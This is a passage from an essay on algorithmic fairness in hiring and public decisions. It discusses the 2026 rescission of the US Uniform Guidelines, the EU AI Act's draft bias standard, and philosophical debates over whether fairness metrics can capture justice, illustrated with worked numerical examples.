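In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on employee selection conflict with Title VII, and the Office of Personnel Management then removed them from its hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* gives the vote as 2–1 on December 8 and notes that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. The EEOC's earlier plan, described in the National Law Review, projected that the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not bind other agencies.

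Employers can still lose a lawsuit over unequal results, but the EEOC will no longer give them a threshold to check their results against. The threshold was a poor test for small groups, but any manager could calculate it. A statistical test is more reliable but takes more expertise, and a small firm without a lawyer or a statistician may stop checking.

On the same day, the EEOC voted to end a rule from 1966 under which large employers file annual reports on the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), Lucas argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate against people outside minority groups, and that the agency can still subpoena data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination." The reports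 counted workers, not applicants, so they could not have revealed the hiring tool's ratio of 0.53. But investigators used them to decide which employers to examine, and subpoenas are little help in making that decision.

### Equity as a defect in a model

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts a model's answers. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers.

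Google called its pictures of the Founding Fathers a mistake, so that example is easy to judge. Neutrality is harder to define for the ten pictures of surveyors, because whether they should match the workforce or the population depends on what one thinks the pictures are for. The order covers only what the government buys, but it treats equity as a fault to remove from a model. EU law, by contrast, requires developers of many systems to look for bias against disadvantaged groups.

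### Article 10 and the draft EU standard

The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The article does not name a fairness metric or an acceptable gap between groups. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, explain that lawmakers left such details to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but once the EU has officially cited it, those that do are presumed to comply with the law.

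The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the standards were late, and lawmakers then backed December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems in areas such as hiring and credit.

The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, which the standards bodies opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026) describes its proposed requirements in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. A provider would first identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It would then choose a metric for each risk, justify the choice and set its tolerances before testing. The provider would record all of this in a "bias profile", which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

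Two providers could reasonably justify different metrics and reach opposite conclusions about the hiring tool. A provider worried about overlooking qualified people in group B would choose equal true positive rates, which the tool meets. Another, worried about shutting group B out of the profession, would choose demographic parity, which the tool does not meet.

Setting the tolerance in advance prevents a provider from choosing a flattering metric after seeing the results. Defenders of Amsterdam's first model were free to do this.

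The draft also puts the burden of proof on the provider, much like the "pessimist" in Himmelreich and colleagues' comparison. Finding no gap in a small test might therefore not be enough. With 50 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B, the actual gap between the hiring tool's true positive rates could still be as large as 17 percentage points by a common statistical standard (1.64 standard errors). To show that the gap was within a tolerance of five points, the provider would need about 350 qualified people from each group, even if the test again found no gap.

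The draft requires testing the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. Output tests can miss unequal outcomes. For example, testing the risk scores in Virginia would not have revealed the judges' unequal sentences.

### Who gets to see the choice

Davis and Schmidt report doubts about whether standards bodies, whose expertise is mainly technical, have the legitimacy to decide what counts as fair. The draft partly avoids this problem by leaving the choice of metric to the provider, but a company has no more legitimacy to make that choice. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the German standards institute DIN, the draft covers bias that is unwanted by the provider and the deployer "according to their specification of the AI system", which is not written by the people the system is used to judge.

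Napolitano's main criticism is that the provider shares the bias profile only with the authorities, so the people affected may never see it. They have some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but no right to know in advance which metric a provider chose, why, or how large a gap it accepts. Most providers of high-risk systems in these areas also assess their own compliance, without an outside audit. Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check only because city staff had shown it the plan.

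Without that information, discovering discrimination depends on someone deciding to investigate. The campaign group Global Witness placed job ads on Facebook in France without targeting either sex. Facebook's algorithm showed the ads for preschool teachers to an audience that was 93% women and the ads for mechanics to one that was 6% women. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that the algorithm finds the people most interested in an ad. The French equality regulator and its Dutch counterpart found the practice discriminatory, but only after outsiders had collected the evidence.

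Publishing every bias profile might lead companies to write vaguer justifications to avoid lawsuits, and few job applicants would read the profiles. But journalists, unions and groups like Global Witness would read them, and they could compare a company's promises with its results.

### One rejected applicant under three sets of rules

Suppose the hiring tool favors people who took a course that schools near group B do not teach, and it rejects a woman from group B who could not take it. Under disparate-impact law, she can use the low ratio to make the employer show that the job requires the course. Even if the employer shows this, she could win by showing that two weeks of training after hiring would work as well.

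If the law covered only intentional discrimination, as Regulation B now does for credit, the employer would not have to give her such a reason. She would need evidence that it had chosen the course to keep group B out.

Under the draft EU standard, the provider would have to justify its choice of metric to regulators rather than to her. It could choose equal true positive rates and treat everyone without the course as unqualified, so her rejection would not count as an error. She could still sue under European laws against indirect discrimination, which resemble disparate impact law, if she found out how the tool had treated other people from group B.

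## Whether a metric can carry a social value without replacing it

A regulator who thinks fairness means equal true positive rates would have no reason to ask why the rejected woman could not take the course. Some critics believe every metric has this problem, because a number calculated from records cannot contain a value such as justice. Others worry more about habit, and expect people who use the number to stop thinking about the value.

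### Two towns with the same table

The first criticism is a logical argument:

1. A fairness metric depends only on recorded quantities, such as decisions, outcomes and group labels.
2. Justice depends partly on other things, including how people came to be in their circumstances, their standing in society, the reasons for a decision and who had a say in it.
3. Two situations can therefore get the same score and differ in justice.
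4. Building a value into a metric means making the two equivalent, so that a situation meets the metric exactly when it achieves the value.
5. Therefore nobody can build justice into a fairness metric.

Suppose employers in two towns, Ashby and Milton, use the original hiring tool. In each town, 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B are qualified, and the tool selects 45 applicants from group A and 24 from group B. In Ashby, the only college that teaches the required course turned away most people from group B. In Milton, the college is free and admits everyone, but many people in group B chose to study something else and are applying for this job as a second choice. Any metric calculated from the table has the same value in both towns, so it cannot show whether the hiring in Ashby is less just.

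People's choices in Milton may be less free than they look, because people tend to want what others have led them to expect. But the argument requires only that the towns differ, and being turned away by the college is surely worse than most influences on a person's choice of course.

The reasons for a decision also matter in law. Selbst, boyd and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that firing someone because of race or gender is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason is generally legal, even though the outcome is the same. Green quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that a political theory that cannot represent an injustice cannot help people identify it. An auditor who relied on equalized odds, which the tool meets in both towns, would find nothing to investigate in Ashby.

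### Recording more of the history

One reply is to collect better records. Suppose researchers ask the 80 unqualified applicants from group B in each town whether the college refused them. It refused 60 in Ashby and none in Milton. A metric that measures the share refused would be 75% in Ashby and 0% in Milton.

A causal model could estimate how much the refusals contribute to the gap. If half of the 60 people in Ashby would have passed the course, group B would have had 50 qualified applicants. The tool would then have selected 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 45 people from group B, the same number as from group A. On this estimate, the refusals account for the whole gap of 21 percentage points in Ashby and none of the gap in Milton.

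The critic can answer with another pair of towns whose colleges each refuse 60 people from group B, one out of prejudice and the other because a flood destroyed its classrooms. Recording the reason would separate these cases, but the critic could then vary something else, such as whether people in group B had a vote on where to rebuild. Each new record reduces the number of cases the metric cannot distinguish, but there is no obvious point at which none would remain.

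Using more records also requires more judgments. Suppose the course costs $500, and a woman with $700 in savings does not apply. The data can include both figures, but someone has to decide whether the price excluded her or she preferred to keep the money. Without that judgment, the causal model cannot attribute any of the gap to exclusion. Fraser would add that no decision procedure can settle whether people have equal standing, however much data it uses. Applicants also may not want an employer to know about their savings and past refusals.

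### Evidence and limits instead of definitions

It is easier to reject the claim that building a value into a metric means making the two equivalent. A government might count a household as poor if its income is below 60% of the national median, but few people think that is what poverty means. A family just above the line may be poor because of its medical bills, and a student just below it may have wealthy parents. The line still helps voters see whether poverty is growing, and parliament can use it to hold ministers to a promise.

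A fairness metric can be evidence in the same way. Suppose inspectors know from thorough past investigations that 30% of employers unfairly shut out some group. Of those employers, 70% have a selection ratio below 0.8, compared with 20% of the others. The chance that an employer with a low ratio is unfair is

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 60%

A low ratio raises the chance that an employer is unfair from 30% to 60%, but it doesn't define unfairness. The employers in Ashby and Milton both have a ratio of 0.53, so the inspectors should visit both towns and find out about the college. The two situations are different but have the same score, which is no more of a problem here than two patients with different illnesses having the same temperature.

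The four-fifths rule has had this role in disparate-impact cases, and Selbst and colleagues warn against equating its threshold with the legal idea.

An institution can also use a metric to set a limit that reflects a social value. A welfare agency might decide to wrongly accuse no more than 2% of the honest claimants in any group. Exceeding that limit would be a reason to stop, but staying within it would not make the agency just, because its staff could still treat claimants with contempt.

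The logical argument therefore shows that a fairness metric is not equivalent to justice, but not that it is useless for pursuing justice. It is harder to keep the two separate when developers train a model to meet the metric. An inspector who sees an odd ratio can ask about the town, but a training algorithm required to keep the gap in selection rates below five percentage points may do so by rejecting qualified people from group A, because its formula contains nothing else about fairness. Someone therefore has to check whether the resulting model serves the social value that the metric was meant to represent.

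### Five traps for designers

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that catch designers who treat fairness as a property of software and leave out its social setting.

| Trap | What designers overlook | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The people who act on a model's output | A tool recommends jail equally often for two groups, but judges overrule it more often for one |
| Portability | Differences between settings | Developers reuse a hiring criterion for bail, where a false positive can cost someone their freedom |
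| Formalism | Parts of fairness that mathematics cannot settle | A company treats the four-fifths threshold as the whole law on disparate impact |
| Ripple effect | Changes in the people and institutions that use a tool | Judges who see risk scores at sentencing may give less weight to rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | The option of using no technology | A court predicts who will miss a hearing without first asking whether poverty keeps people away |

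To see how the framing trap works, suppose a tool recommends jail for 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white ones. Judges follow the advice for 80% of the Black defendants it would jail but only 60% of the white ones, so they jail 24% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. The developer's guarantee of equal treatment holds for the tool's recommendations but not for the judges' decisions.

The formalism trap is the closest to the charge that metrics replace values. Selbst and colleagues argue that the meaning of discrimination changes through court cases, legislation and campaigns, so fixing one definition in software means taking a side. They also borrow the idea of "rhetorical closure" from the sociology of technology, where developers declare a problem solved, sometimes after redefining it to suit the solution they already have. A team that defines fairness as equal error rates can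 declare its model fair without ever hearing about the college in Ashby.

The paper explains how designers can make these mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often they do. It recommends asking whose problem each mathematical definition solves. It doesn't tell designers to give up these definitions, and they can ask this question while still using metrics as evidence.

### Putting unlike harms on one scale

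Sociologists use the word "commensuration" for comparing different things by a common measure. Suppose a welfare agency scores its fraud model by adding 4 points for each overpayment it catches and subtracting 1 for each honest claimant it sends for investigation. A new version catches 10 more overpayments and sends 30 more honest people for investigation. Its score rises by 40 − 30 = 10 points, so the agency counts it as an improvement. One of those 30 people may think it was wrong to search her home without good reason, and that catching overpayments elsewhere doesn't make up for it. Her complaint enters the score only as a 1-point deduction.

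An agency that adopts the new version without scoring it on a common scale still makes the comparison, because it accepts three needless investigations for each extra overpayment it catches. If the agency publishes its weights, the woman at least has something specific to dispute.

She may find it hard to win that dispute. In *A Sociology of Quantification*, Espeland and Stevens (2008) call for an "ethics of numbers" and say sociologists should study features of quantification such as the authority of numbers and how people react to being measured. An official may find it easier to defend a gain of 10 points than a policy of searching innocent people's homes, even though the points depend on a judgment about those searches.

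### Goodhart's law

People also change their behavior to improve a number. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to the four-fifths rule. Regulators meant the rule to help diagnose discrimination, but some practitioners made it a target and overlooked other kinds of bias.

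Suppose an employer interviews 45 people from group A and 24 from group B, a ratio of 0.53. It then interviews 12 more people from group B whom it has already decided not to hire. The ratio rises to 36/45, or 0.8, which is enough to pass, but nobody else gets a job. If many unfair employers did this, the ratio would stop being evidence of unfairness. Say the share of unfair employers with a ratio below 0.8 fell from 70% to 20%, the same share as among other employers. An employer with a low ratio would then have a 30% chance of being unfair, which is what the inspectors would have assumed without the ratio.

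Faking is a serious problem for anyone who defends metrics as evidence, but some metrics are easier to fake than others. A company can easily interview more people from group B without hiring any of them. It is much harder to raise the number of people from group B who still work for the company two years later without hiring and keeping them.

The draft EU standard is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because providers that fix their metrics and tolerances in advance have a known target to aim at. Regulators could reduce the problem by adding unannounced checks.

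### Value capture

An employer that holds fake interviews does so knowingly, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is more concerned with sincere people. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) says value capture occurs when people with rich or still-developing values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, often a number, and they adopt that version unchanged and it comes to dominate their reasoning. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says the simplified version "takes over".

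Nguyen's main evidence comes from a study of US law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as academic research or serving poor communities nearby, and applicants had to think about what they wanted. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to assume the highest-ranked school was the best, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions. The schools were partly responding to pressure, because those that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants. Many students, however, seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake.

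Warning people about a metric's limits may not stop it from replacing the value it measures. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and competed for higher places, although no reward depended on their rank.

Something similar could happen at a lender whose staff set out to help people banks had excluded. They track the gap in approval rates between groups. Five years later they still say they care about exclusion, but they call a model fair whenever the gap is below three percentage points. When a housing charity tells them that the lender's deposit rule keeps most single mothers from applying, they reply that the gap is only 1.5 points. Nguyen calls this "application capture", because people still describe their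 value in the old words but use only the metric to apply it.

Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong. Ready-made values save effort and are easy to share, but they may fit a person's life badly, so Nguyen wants people to adapt their values to their own experience. This argument works better for a runner choosing a goal than for a lender. A lender that adapted its definition of fairness to its own circumstances might change it to protect its profits, so applicants are safer with a standard that the lender cannot adjust alone. The main harm in the lender's case is to people like the single mothers, whose complaint the staff no longer take seriously.

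Nguyen also describes a safer way to use a number. Someone who wants to be healthier can aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether they feel better, and change or drop the target if they do not. The target remains "revisable and discardable" because they judge it against their own idea of health.

### The case for abandoning statistical fairness

Brusseau, in *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness*, thinks no such safeguards can rescue fairness metrics, and calls on researchers to stop working on them and delete what they have done. His basic complaint is that the field gets its ethics from mathematics. He argues that fairness has consistently meant treating equals equally and unequals unequally in proportion since Aristotle, and that people should start from that idea and only then calculate.

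He argues that the field confuses fairness with equality, although hiring and admissions mostly involve treating people unequally. He thinks each metric reflects only one side's perspective. For example, reducing the number of people jailed unnecessarily helps defendants but can create new victims of crime. He also argues that researchers mistake the effects of a group's size for bias.

Brusseau's last objection is to starting with fixed groups, such as women and men, and then asking whether a system treats them fairly. Women get breast cancer far more often than men, so they also receive more false alarms. Equalizing the false alarms without missing more cancers in women would mean deliberately giving some men wrong results. He would instead compare individuals, check that the system treats them consistently, and let those comparisons determine the groups.

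The cancer example is a good reason not to change predictions merely to equalize error rates, but not a reason to stop calculating those rates. Some of his other objections are mistaken. Equalized odds still allows unequal treatment, since it lets an employer prefer qualified applicants. The objection about group size does not apply to ProPublica's analysis, which compared rates. If a tool wrongly flags 20% of 1,000 harmless people in one group and 20% of 500 in another, it flags 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second, but the false positive rates are equal. ProPublica found a gap in these rates, and different base rates explain only part of it.

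Brusseau's alternative also works badly in Ashby. The hiring tool could pass his fairness test by treating everyone who lacks the course the same way. He accepts that an algorithm can be perfectly fair even if it is always wrong. Under his test, the 60 people whom the college refused would have no complaint against the tool, and without figures for their group they would struggle to show a pattern.

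He is right that people should decide what fairness requires before they choose a formula. Researchers who derive metrics from theories of distributive justice try to do this, so his demand is a reason to choose metrics differently, not to abandon them.

### Injustice that nobody counts

Abebe and colleagues defend measurement while accepting much of the criticism. They agree that equalizing college offers between groups could become an easy substitute for improving high schools in poor areas. They see fairness metrics primarily as diagnostic tools and consider it a mistake to present them as solutions.

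Injustice is easy to deny when no one has measured it. If a dozen women from group B complain that an employer rejected them unfairly, the employer can give a different reason for each rejection and may believe every one of them. Only a count can show that the rejections form a pattern. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that they worked much less well for women and people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM reported improving their systems in response. Further research and campaigning led some governments to question, limit or ban face recognition in some settings, so the measurements also helped people who did not want more accurate face recognition.

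Writing a value down as a formula can also make it easier to challenge. An employer that promises to hire the "most qualified" person lets each manager decide privately what that means, whereas a model needs a definition that others can examine. Abebe and colleagues give the example of pretrial tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Bail law concerns a narrower risk, that the defendant will flee or violently hurt someone. People often miss court dates because they have no transport or mistake the time. Because the tools had a stated target, critics could show that they exaggerated how dangerous defendants were.

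Diagnosing a problem does not guarantee that it will be fixed. As Abebe and colleagues acknowledge, the extent of homelessness and mass incarceration is well known, but there is too little agreement or political will to deal with them. Numbers can also make it easier to deny that a problem exists. The lender's staff could dismiss the charity's complaint because they had a gap of 1.5 points to cite. Measurement helps people whose disadvantage appears in the metric but can hurt other disadvantaged people.

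### Keeping a metric answerable to the value

A metric stays under control, in Nguyen's sense, only if someone can compare it with the value and act on the result. That requires four things, each with drawbacks: a stated purpose for the metric, a named group to judge whether it still serves that purpose, a way to revise the metric, and the option not to build the system.

The employer could explain that it compares true positive rates because qualified people deserve the same chance, and add that this comparison does not cover people who could not get the training. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are disputes about values. They want people to debate those values openly, because the mathematics makes it harder for those affected to take part. But openness brings conflict, and Abebe and colleagues note that legislators often word laws vaguely because no majority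 would support anything more specific. A written reason can also be legally risky. In the EEOC chair's view of US law, an employer that admits choosing a metric for its racial results may be creating evidence against itself.

Naming the judges lets people object to the choice of judges. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers otherwise tend to favor groups that already have a voice or know the researchers. For the hiring tool, the group should include people from group B whom the tool rejected. This takes time and money, perhaps more than an employer expects. In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2025) argues that the public and experts cannot in practice package values and hand them to each other. Winsberg is writing about science in general, but if the argument applies here, the judges would have to do more than set a tolerance of five points. They would have to take part while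 developers decide what counts as qualified. After months of this, they might come to see the tool as the developers do.

Revising a metric makes results harder to compare over time. Suppose the gap in true positive rates falls from 20 points to 5 in the year that the employer changes its definition of "qualified". Also calculating that year's gap under the old definition might give 18 points, which would mean that most of the apparent improvement came from the new definition. The employer could also revise a metric to escape a bad result, which is a reason to require the judges' approval.

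Deciding not to build a system is most useful before an institution has invested in it. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check only after years of work and a pilot on real applicants. Selbst and colleagues advise strongly resisting a new technology when its setting is too complex to model properly. But if the institution doesn't build the system, the existing process continues, and its biases may be worse and harder to detect. People with the power to refuse a tool may also block one that would have helped others.

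If all four conditions were met, the employers in Ashby and Milton could reach different decisions from the same table. In Ashby, judges whom the college had refused would see that the employer's stated reason left them out. They could ask the employer to count the refusals or to train people after hiring them. In Milton, judges from group B might explain that they had wanted to study something else, and leave the tool unchanged.
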